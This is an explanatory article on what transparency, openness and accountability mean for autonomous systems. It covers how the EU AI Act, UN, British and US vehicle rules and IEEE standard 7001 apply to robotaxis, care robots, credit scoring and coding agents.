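# Transparency, openness and accountability in the regulation of autonomous systems

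## What transparency, openness and accountability mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or piece of software that makes decisions in response to what it senses or receives, with varying degrees of human intervention. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones that fly without a pilot, and software agents that carry out office work. Governments that allow such systems on roads and in hospitals and public offices usually attach conditions. Three of these recur in laws, standards and ethics codes: people should be able to find out what the system does and why (transparency), outsiders should be able to check it (openness), and somebody should have to answer for it (accountability). A rule that secures one of the three may do nothing for the other two, although the words often appear together as if each implied the others.

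### Autonomy, automation and AI

The definition above follows the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, including standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of that standard, which covers systems ranging from vehicles, care robots and robot toys to chatbots, medical diagnosis programs and loan recommenders. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasises that an autonomous system acts with little or no supervision, and it counts people as part of the system along with software and machines. Including people matters because many questions about a driverless taxi service, for example, are really about its mechanics, its remote staff and the managers who choose where the cars go.

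*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 research review by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, distinguishes autonomy from automation by predictability. Automated equipment is generally fully deterministic, whereas autonomous systems are harder to predict because they often rely on perception, learning and self-adaptation. The review also distinguishes autonomy from AI, giving the examples of an autopilot that follows fixed rules, which is autonomous but doesn't use AI, and a recommendation engine, which uses AI but isn't autonomous.

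These two distinctions are hard to reconcile, since a rule-based autopilot is about as deterministic as software gets. The example is a better guide than the criterion, because the autopilot is autonomous in the sense that no person is choosing at the moment the aircraft turns, however engineers produced the software. A person still picks the film, so the recommendation engine is not autonomous. The loan recommenders on the IEEE list also only make recommendations, but whether they are autonomous depends on how the bank uses them. If a clerk forwards every recommendation unread, the program is making the decision, even if the bank calls it a recommendation.

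The difference between autonomy and learning matters to regulators because a law about AI may not cover a rule-based autopilot at all. Learning also tends to make a system hard to understand, while autonomy removes the person who would otherwise have monitored it and been accountable for it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards something they rely on, while trustworthiness is whatever gives them good reason to rely on it. Máté and colleagues point out that users may not trust a sound system because they cannot assess it, and may trust a system that does not deserve it. The aim is therefore calibration, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, people will rely on a system to act safely only if it demonstrably does so.

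A useful notion of trustworthiness has to cover the people who build and run a system as well as the system itself. Older theories of trust between people include benevolence and integrity. Máté and colleagues leave both out as separate dimensions because a machine cannot intend good or be honest in the way a human can. That is right about machines, but a company can be dishonest about its machine, and they acknowledge that people rely on a system partly because they have confidence in the organisations behind it.

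Policy documents often fail to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found 28 that referred to trust. Several, especially from the private sector, called for more trust in AI, while a smaller number argued that trust may reduce scrutiny of those who produce it. That worry is serious, because more trust in an unsafe system exposes more people to it. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) explain in *Legal Provocations for HCI* that the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act instead treated trustworthiness as the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The proposal placed duties on providers, who could be fined for neglecting them even if the public trusted their systems.

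### Four definitions of transparency

*On the path to the future*, an article on the EU's AI rules, notes that transparency has no universal definition. Each field defines the term to suit its own needs. Four definitions cover most uses, and they differ in what people are meant to learn.

The narrowest definition of transparency comes from Britain. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) sets out five rules that a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science drafted in 2010 and put online in 2011. The fourth rule forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The group was concerned that manufacturers of robot companions could exploit owners' attachment by claiming that the robots had needs that cost money to meet. Anyone who deals with a robot should therefore be able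 to find out what it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. The group found this rule the hardest of the five to phrase, and left open whether the remedy was a visible bar-code, a public register or something else. A six-wheeled delivery robot meets the rule because it is visibly a robot, but the rule does not require anyone to explain why it ran into someone.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the Commission recruited, go further. Winfield and colleagues summarise the guidelines' idea of transparency as traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct how a result came about. Explainability requires explanations that suit the person receiving them. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, which includes what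 the British rule requires.

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), adopted by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that those who build and operate AI systems should provide information that helps people understand what the systems can and cannot do, know when they are interacting with one, and understand, "where feasible and useful", what led to a given output. The information should also enable anyone harmed by an output to challenge it. Someone who learns why a program refused her a loan, but cannot use that knowledge to challenge the refusal, has received only part of what the OECD recommends. The 2024 revision also placed traceability under accountability, while the European guidelines keep it under transparency, so the same logbook can count towards either principle.

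IEEE's definition is the most exact. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. These conditions exclude reassuring falsehoods, long files that omit the causes, and source code given to a layperson. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. Because transparency depends on the stakeholder, the same file can be transparent to an accident investigator and opaque to the person in the accident, so the standard grades transparency separately for five audiences. Of the four definitions, this is the most useful to a regulator because it provides grounds for finding that a particular disclosure is not transparent.

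Transparency is also the hardest requirement to satisfy. A designer can explain the causes of a decision only if somebody knows them, and Winfield and colleagues concede that transparency may be very difficult to build into systems that use neural networks or that keep learning. *On the path to the future* adds that a company can comply by disclosing so much material that the important fact is hard to find. A system that changes as it learns may also no longer match an earlier description, even if that description was complete.

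### Openness

Openness is the degree to which people outside the company and its regulator can inspect, test or reuse the system, its data or its records. Who has access and what they can access vary independently. For example, researchers may be allowed to test a product but not to see its code, and journalists may be able to read accident reports about a vehicle that no outsider has examined.

A system that only officials can inspect is not open. Under the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Urquhart and colleagues describe it, an outside body assessing certain high-risk systems could obtain full access to the training and testing data and, on a reasoned request, the source code. This would have made the system highly transparent to that body but left it closed to everyone else.

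There are good reasons to keep some things closed. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and people who know a system well enough can game it. Boden and colleagues were "very much in favour" of open-source software, but they worried about what amateur hackers might do with code that controls a physical machine, and asked whether there are limits to what should be openly available. Anyone who demands openness therefore has to argue for how much is appropriate, which someone who demands honesty does not.

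### Accountability as a relation

Accountability has suffered most from overuse. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions and tried to rescue it by returning to its roots in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed. Today the powerful give account to others, but accountability is still a relation between two parties. An actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences".

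Bovens sets seven conditions for accountability: (1) an actor has a relationship with a forum, (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. Much of what is called accountability does not meet these conditions. A press release does not, because the company was free to stay silent and addressed no one in particular. Neither does a public consultation, because it takes place before the decision and an account is given afterwards. Transparency alone does not meet the conditions either. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability, but publishing information does not ensure that any specific forum examines it.

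Scholars have disagreed about whether the last condition belongs in the definition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it an actor is only supplying information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. The penalty may also come from another body, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

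Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review that identified 113 rival conceptions in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. Their own survey nevertheless finds a common core much like Bovens's: someone who gives the account, someone who receives it, a domain it concerns, a process, and powers to act on the result. They also point to remedies other than punishment, such as correcting the error, paying compensation and taking steps to prevent a recurrence. An injured person may care much more about these than about a fine.

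With autonomous systems it is often unclear who the actor is. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines variously named developers, designers, institutions and industry as the responsible actors, and disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Boden and colleagues insisted that a robot is a tool and never legally responsible for anything. Their fifth rule requires that people can find out who is legally responsible for a robot, perhaps through a register like the one for British cars, which would give an aggrieved person a place to start. Cranefield and Oren, however, investigate how software agents might demand accounts from one another and give them. The two positions are partly compatible, because a program that can give a good account of its actions helps any forum. But a program has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, so a person or company has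 to be answerable for it.

### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

A system can be transparent, open or accountable without being all three, as a hypothetical accident shows. A delivery robot rolls out of a gateway at dusk and knocks down a woman on the pavement, breaking her wrist.

Suppose the company writes to her within the week and explains, honestly and plainly, that low sun dazzled the camera, the software classified her as a shadow, and the robot did not brake. She now knows why it happened. But she has transparency without openness or accountability, because no independent engineer is allowed to examine the robot or its data, no authority has the power to question the company, and the company carries on as before.

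Now suppose a different company publishes its source code and raw sensor logs online for anyone to download. The files are useless to her, and the few volunteers who open them cannot agree on what they show. The robot does not display its operator's name, and the operator has no duty to talk to anyone. Although the system is fully open, she still has no explanation and nobody to complain to.

In a third version, the code is secret and the robot runs on a neural network whose behaviour even its makers cannot reconstruct. A regulator summons the operator and asks how it tested the robot and why it sent the robot out at dusk. The regulator finds the answers inadequate, suspends the operator's licence and orders compensation. The operator has had to account for its conduct, although nobody has learned why the robot failed to stop.

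This last version gives some reason to doubt the claim of Winfield and colleagues that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. A forum needs information, and Bovens makes supplying it the first stage of any account. But that information may be about what the company did, and a regulator can reasonably blame a company for releasing a machine that the company could not explain. Without an explanation of the machine, however, the regulator cannot tell which fault caused the injury and loses much of the chance of preventing the next one.

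### From record to consequence

Accountability for an accident depends on five steps. A person or device records what happened, the record passes to another party, that party understands it, a body with authority judges the conduct, and consequences follow.

Scholars of government have long used similar sequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* starts with a duty to give reasons and moves on to debate, and Cranefield and Oren report a scheme with phases for information, debate and judgment. These schemes were developed for human officials, who can remember what they did and speak for themselves. A machine leaves a usable record only if an engineer has arranged for one in advance, and someone then has to interpret the data. A sequence for autonomous systems therefore needs separate steps for recording and understanding.

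Transparency depends on the first three links and accountability needs the last two as well, while openness lets more people receive the record and try to make sense of it. A break near the start is hard to repair later. If the robot has overwritten its log, even a well-staffed regulator has to rely on witnesses and the company's recollection. The sequence can also start before an accident. *On the path to the future* distinguishes retrospective transparency, which explains a particular decision, from prospective transparency, which describes in advance how a system works. A test report, for example, can reach a regulator before the robot makes its first delivery. Bovens counts prevention and anticipation as part of accountability, and a company that knows someone will ask about its tests has a reason to run them.

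### Is transparency fundamental?

Much of the case for calling transparency fundamental rests on how often guidelines mention it. In a 2019 survey of 84 guidelines, Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. Responsibility, a heading that included accountability, appeared in 60. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but later writers on transparency, including Winfield and colleagues, still cited the figure for transparency.

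The survey counted 73 of its 84 documents as referring to transparency, which shows that the term was popular with people writing AI guidelines in those years but is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The 73 figure combines eight different terms, including explainability, interpretability, disclosure and "showing", and the guidelines disagreed about what companies should disclose: source code, uses of data, known limitations, even investments in AI. Few of them defined responsibility or accountability, and openness is not among the survey's eleven principles. The sample is also geographically skewed, with American and British issuers behind more than a third of the documents and no African or South American country represented in its own right.

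A better argument is that other things depend on transparency. Jobin and colleagues quote the view that it is "proethical", meaning that it enables or impairs other ethical practices but is not itself an ethical principle. EU law, for example, requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions that are clear enough for a court to review the decisions and for the person concerned to challenge them. If an authority relies on a program whose outputs it cannot explain, that person still has the right to challenge the decision, but the right is very hard to exercise. *On the path to the future* accordingly treats transparency as a necessary condition for procedural rights and for trust, not as an end in itself. On that reading, transparency can be called fundamental, but its value depends on whether someone can use the information.

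### Ability and assessability

Researchers have not agreed on a list of fundamental characteristics for autonomous systems. In a rapid review, which gives up some rigour for speed, Máté and colleagues examined 128 works. They found 112 by manual search and citation tracking, and the other 16 by screening 343 database records with the help of a language model. They found broad agreement on themes such as dependability, transparency and security, but no accepted taxonomy that included measurements, and existing schemes listed anywhere from 5 to more than 40 characteristics. This is partly because researchers define "autonomous system" differently, emphasise different aspects of autonomy, write for different audiences and deal with applications that carry very different levels of risk.

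Their own proposal has two pillars, ability and assessability. Ability is the system's capacity to dependably do what its makers intend, and it consists of validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is the extent to which the people concerned can evaluate the system's behaviour and justify their confidence in it, and it includes transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Privacy and fairness fall outside both pillars because they concern what the intended behaviour should be, and designers add them where the setting calls for them.

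The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, cares whether it covers the floor, gets stuck or leaks pictures from its camera, and wants simple status messages. A certification agency wants failure statistics, evidence of electrical safety and a log of who has had access to the data. Accountability is essential to the agency but is not among the owner's concerns.

Support for the model is still modest. Máté and colleagues mapped 20 earlier works onto the pillars, but they present the mapping as an interpretation and say that the model needs empirical validation. They also note that measures of assessability are less standardised than measures of ability. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) had already made a comparable division, using eight categories and placing transparency under "regulatability", separate from functionality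 and reliability. Máté and colleagues drew on that study, so it can hardly count as independent confirmation.

The division is still persuasive, because explanations do not make a system more dependable. According to earlier work that Máté and colleagues report, explanations improve predictability, and through it the user's trust. If a delivery robot has weak brakes, its maker can publish the stopping distance, fit a recorder and explain every collision in plain language without making the robot stop any sooner. The information makes a difference only if it reaches someone who acts on it, such as an engineer who replaces the brakes or a regulator who takes the robot off the pavement.

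If a robot signals its turns clearly, pedestrians can keep out of its way, and fewer of them get hurt even though its brakes are no better. The street is safer because safety depends on everyone in it. But this benefit relies on pedestrians responding to the signal, so they take over part of the work of avoiding a collision. It disappears for a small child or for someone who cannot see the lights.

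Accountability fits the second pillar, assessment, less well than transparency does. Máté and colleagues define accountability as a mechanism that links an event, after the fact, to a natural or legal person, and under that definition it does belong there. But Bovens's definition also includes consequences. A company that could lose its licence over weak brakes has a reason to pay for better ones, so accountability can improve the machine's ability as well as people's means of judging it.

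## Which laws and standards cover which systems

No single law governs autonomous systems. A driverless taxi comes under vehicle law and a program that scores loan applicants comes under the EU's AI Act, while few rules cover an AI agent that writes software. Which rules apply usually depends more on a system's purpose and the kind of product it belongs to than on how autonomous it is. Several of the most important rules exist but do not yet apply to anyone.

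### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has the widest scope of these laws. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because the definition requires inference, it probably excludes rule-based autopilots.

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. Under the AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that uses a credit-scoring program is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it wrote the program itself. Companies outside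 the EU also have duties if people use their systems' output in the EU.

The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, most of them since February 2025. Article 50 sets transparency duties for chatbots and systems that generate content. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems are subject to by far the most duties. A system can be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, assessing students, scoring credit or managing road traffic. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I.

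The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

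Even then, the duties will not apply to many systems already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, and once one unit has been lawfully sold, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. A bank could therefore buy a scoring program in 2028 that the vendor first sold in 2027, and neither the bank nor the vendor would have any high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant change, since developers update such programs often.

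National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some systems that companies build on them.

### Why driverless cars escape most of the AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI safety components in cars as high-risk, but almost none of its high-risk duties apply to them. A car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, appears to fall into this category.

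Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Section A contains the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products, and the Act's duties apply alongside these laws. Section B contains the laws on cars, farm vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft, including some drones. Under Article 2(2), as amended, only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products: the classification rule itself, an article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and schedule reviews. The Act's duties to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight do not apply to these systems.

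The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are supposed to reach cars through vehicle law rather than directly. Article 109 of the Act obliges the Commission to take them "into account" when it writes detailed rules under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. This obligation is weak and has no deadline. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I to incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

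The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which affects many care robots and probably the pavement delivery robot of the earlier example. The Commission has a firmer obligation for machinery. It must write the AI requirements into machinery law, keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and have the new rules apply by 2 August 2028, whereas carmakers have no equivalent timetable. The new rules must also reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

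The AI Act's carve-out for vehicles is defensible because an outside authority has to approve a driverless car before anyone can sell it. By contrast, among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Providers of other systems, such as those for credit scoring, assess their own. But vehicle type approval is mainly about safety and environmental performance, and it does not address fundamental rights such as non-discrimination as the AI Act does.

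The exemption also applies to individual systems rather than whole companies. If a robotaxi firm uses AI to screen job applicants for its remote assistance centre, that AI is high-risk under Annex III. So is an AI system that a city uses as a safety component in managing its traffic, even though the driverless cars in that traffic are exempt.

### EU and UN vehicle rules

EU law has allowed manufacturers to sell driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022. The manufacturer applies for type approval, and a national approval authority or its technical service assesses the driving system. The law capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It kept the cap for robotaxis.

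International rules for automated driving systems are coming. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted common requirements for these systems. It held two votes because the rules fall under two treaties with different members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and their vote was unanimous. If one of these countries approves a vehicle, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. Countries that vote for a rule under the 1998 agreement must put it through their own legislative process, and manufacturers don't have to follow the rule until that process is complete.

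The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. It is not in force yet either. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the agreement's parties on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the process. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the wait as roughly one month, which is shorter than the formal procedure takes.

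Manufacturers will have to satisfy the national approval authorities, mainly through a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. National and local laws, not the UN rules, still govern where a driverless taxi may operate and who may run one.

### Britain

Britain has put most of its rules for driverless vehicles into one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the stages of regulation. Type approval establishes whether the vehicle meets technical standards, and officials will apply the UN regulation at this stage. Authorisation then establishes whether it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. After that, a regulator monitors safety data and can impose sanctions, and a separate body investigates incidents.

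The Act divides responsibility between two roles, which the same company may fill. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the no-user-in-charge operator oversees journeys in vehicles with no responsible person on board. The Secretary of State for Transport decides on authorisation.

Most of the UK's self-driving regime depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make, and the government expects the full regime in the second half of 2027. But Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that companies have been able to apply since May 2026 for permits to run passenger services, which require the consent of local authorities or transport bodies. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to the public as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised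 it. They cannot use those words for a driver-assistance system that needs a person to watch the road, however capable it is.

### The United States

American law divides power over driverless vehicles between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for the design and performance of new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, so no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. Once a model is on sale, NHTSA investigates defects and orders recalls.

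States license drivers, register vehicles, and write the rules on traffic and insurance. They may not set a different standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, but they can decide who may operate a driverless service. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Requirements vary by state, and the same robotaxi may need far less paperwork elsewhere.

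The American vote for the UN rules has not changed this division. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules as a framework for signatories on how to regulate. The rules would have to become American law before they could bind an American manufacturer.

### Where software agents stand

The AI Act has no separate risk class for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. The July amendment mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes used to record which technologies an assessment body is competent to assess. An agent is high-risk only if it meets the same tests as any other system, as one that ranks job applicants does. An agent that writes and tests code is generally not high-risk, even if it runs commands on a company's servers for hours without supervision.

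Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, and the Act places separate duties on the companies that provide these models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market by then. Only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

If a start-up builds its agent on another firm's model, national authorities supervise the agent. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office generally supervises the agent as well as the model. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to provide access to the system, but it has few duties to enforce against a typical coding agent beyond the general bans and Article 50.

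California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, also focus on models. They place duties on developers of the most powerful models, not on every company that builds an agent with one. Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers agents directly, but it is voluntary.

This leaves gaps, most clearly for a start-up that builds an office agent on someone else's model. The duties for model makers don't apply because the start-up did not make the model, and the high-risk duties don't apply because general office work is not in Annex III.

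An employer that starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, because it has changed what the agent is for. The original maker would normally have to help by supplying documentation and technical access. But under the amended Article 25, it owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its agent into a high-risk system. A statement to that effect in the product's terms could therefore leave the employer responsible for a system it has no means of documenting.

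The Act also largely excludes agents still in development, because it exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Such testing is fairly easy to identify for a robot, which has to leave the laboratory, but much harder to identify for an agent that reaches the open internet during a test.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

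The IEEE's transparency standard, 7001, is voluntary. A company can promise a customer that it will follow the standard, but no regulator can fine a company merely for failing to meet it. Most technical standards are voluntary when they first appear, though legislators can give them legal force.

In the EU, standards usually gain legal effect as harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a standard that covers particular legal requirements, then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets those requirements. A company may comply in another way, but it must show that its method is sufficient. Most companies prefer the presumption, so a legally voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory in practice. The IEEE is not one of the European organisations, so its standard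 7001 could become the basis of a harmonised standard only if one of them adopted it or drew on it.

A presumption of conformity can also carry over from one law to another. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI, a robot maker that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will have the presumption under machinery law too. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice under the AI Act have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

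Legislators can also write a technical text directly into a law, which makes it compulsory. The EU's valet parking rules do this with the UN regulations on steering and braking, so a car with a conventional driving mode must meet them to get approval.

Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards companies would rely on to meet them were unfinished.

### Four systems compared

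The table lists the main binding rules for four systems as of December 2026. A care robot appears under two sets of rules because its maker may sell it as a machine or, if it has a medical purpose, as a medical device.

| System | EU AI Act | Other binding law | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | High-risk in name, but exempt from nearly all the duties | EU type approval, with a cap of 1,500 registrations a year per type; UN Regulation 185 from about the end of January 2027, unless too many countries object; Britain's 2024 Act, partly in force; US federal safety standards and state permits | National approval authorities; Britain's Secretary of State for Transport; NHTSA and state agencies |
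| Care robot | As a machine, exempt from nearly all the high-risk duties; as a medical device that needs outside assessment, high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | EU machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028, or EU medical device law | National market surveillance authorities |
| Credit-scoring system | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, except for older systems whose design has not changed significantly | EU data protection law, already in force | Financial supervisors; data protection authorities |
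| Coding agent | Usually not high-risk; Article 50 where it applies; separate duties for the provider of the underlying model | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for developers of the most powerful models | The AI Office if one company makes both model and agent, otherwise national authorities; state authorities in the US |

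## Grading transparency for five different audiences

IEEE standard 7001 sets out a scale of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences. For a given level, an assessor makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether a system has the property described. A hospital could, for example, write "level 3 for accident investigators" into a contract for cleaning robots and later check whether the supplier had delivered it. A contract that required only "transparency" would leave the meaning of the term open to dispute.

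The five audiences are users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who chaired the working group, had proposed them in *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017). He started from the premise that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision.

IEEE (2022) approved the final text of the standard in December 2021 and published it the following March. The standard mainly covers systems that could cause harm, which IEEE defines to include economic and reputational damage as well as injury. It also covers the engineering process and the data used to train a system, but not the transparency of one system to another, such as when software agents demand explanations from each other.

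### From an ideal to a test

Winfield and colleagues made transparency testable by looking at what people can find out, since it cannot be measured directly like energy consumption. After an accident, an investigator may discover nothing or may be able to reconstruct a detailed timeline, and the standard sets thresholds between those extremes. Each level describes a property, such as a log with a time stamp on every command, and the assessor checks only whether that property is demonstrably present.

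The working group chose five levels as a compromise between fine gradation and visible differences between levels. It wrote level 1 to match what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add, and the higher levels to go beyond normal practice. The final standard keeps this structure, with levels that run from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

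The table gives the levels for users and accident investigators. Its wording follows the 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues on the draft standard, which shortened the requirements and limited them to robots. The other levels described below also come from that paper.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
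| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and other moving parts |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
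| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot earns level 4 only if it also meets levels 1, 2 and 3. The evidence required at the higher levels is of little use without the evidence from the lower ones. If a care robot's log records "obstacle ahead" as the reason for a sudden turn, an investigator needs the sensor readings to check whether there was an obstacle, and the time stamps to tell whether the robot turned before or after the patient fell.

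The users' levels are not cumulative because they are different ways of helping a person understand the same machine. A designer can supply an interactive simulation instead of a manual, or supply both. The "why" function explains something that has already happened, while the "what if" function lets an owner ask, for example, what the robot would do if she fell down, and so learn to predict its behavior. A grade for users is therefore a list of levels rather than a single score, since a robot with only level 4 could answer hypothetical questions but have no manual.

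For the public, level 1 requires a system to make clear that it is an autonomous machine, much as the British robot principles do. Level 2 adds information about where its sensors are and what data it stores. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and also get a simulation of it at level 3. Higher levels may give them the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests, including details of the training data if the system learns. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the machine: certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, ethical governance processes at level 3 and complete audit trails at level 4.

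### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

An assessor can use the standard to grade an existing product (a System Transparency Assessment), and a designer can use it to set the levels a planned product must reach (a System Transparency Specification). Winfield and colleagues illustrated both procedures with fictional robots.

RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear that recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, talks through a chatbot, and can shuffle and crawl. An ethical risk assessment had already found that a child might come to believe the bear cared for them, that hackers might get into it, and that an accident would be almost impossible to investigate without an event log. The transparency assessment therefore assumed that the makers had added a recorder. RoboTED earned levels 1 and 2 for users, because it came with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide, and level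 1 for the public, because it announced that it was a robot whenever it woke up. It earned level 2 for certifiers, investigators and lawyers.

The grade for investigators is useful only if someone is responsible for investigating. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, pointed out that no agency had this responsibility for accidents with robots in private homes. Even if a robot teddy bear kept a good log, nobody would have a duty to read it after an accident.

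The specification is for a vacuum cleaner that an imaginary company, nextVac, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company talks to staff and cleaning contractors, writes the transparency specification, drafts a design from it and assesses the design's ethical risks. It repeats these steps until the design is feasible and meets the needs the company has found. nextVac chooses levels 1 and 2 for users, level 2 for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers.

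It also has to justify not aiming for higher grades. The cleaner has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, so users have little reason to question it. It does not learn, so investigators can manage without a log of the reasons for its actions. These justifications may be more useful than the grades, because a hospital can dispute them before anyone builds the machine.

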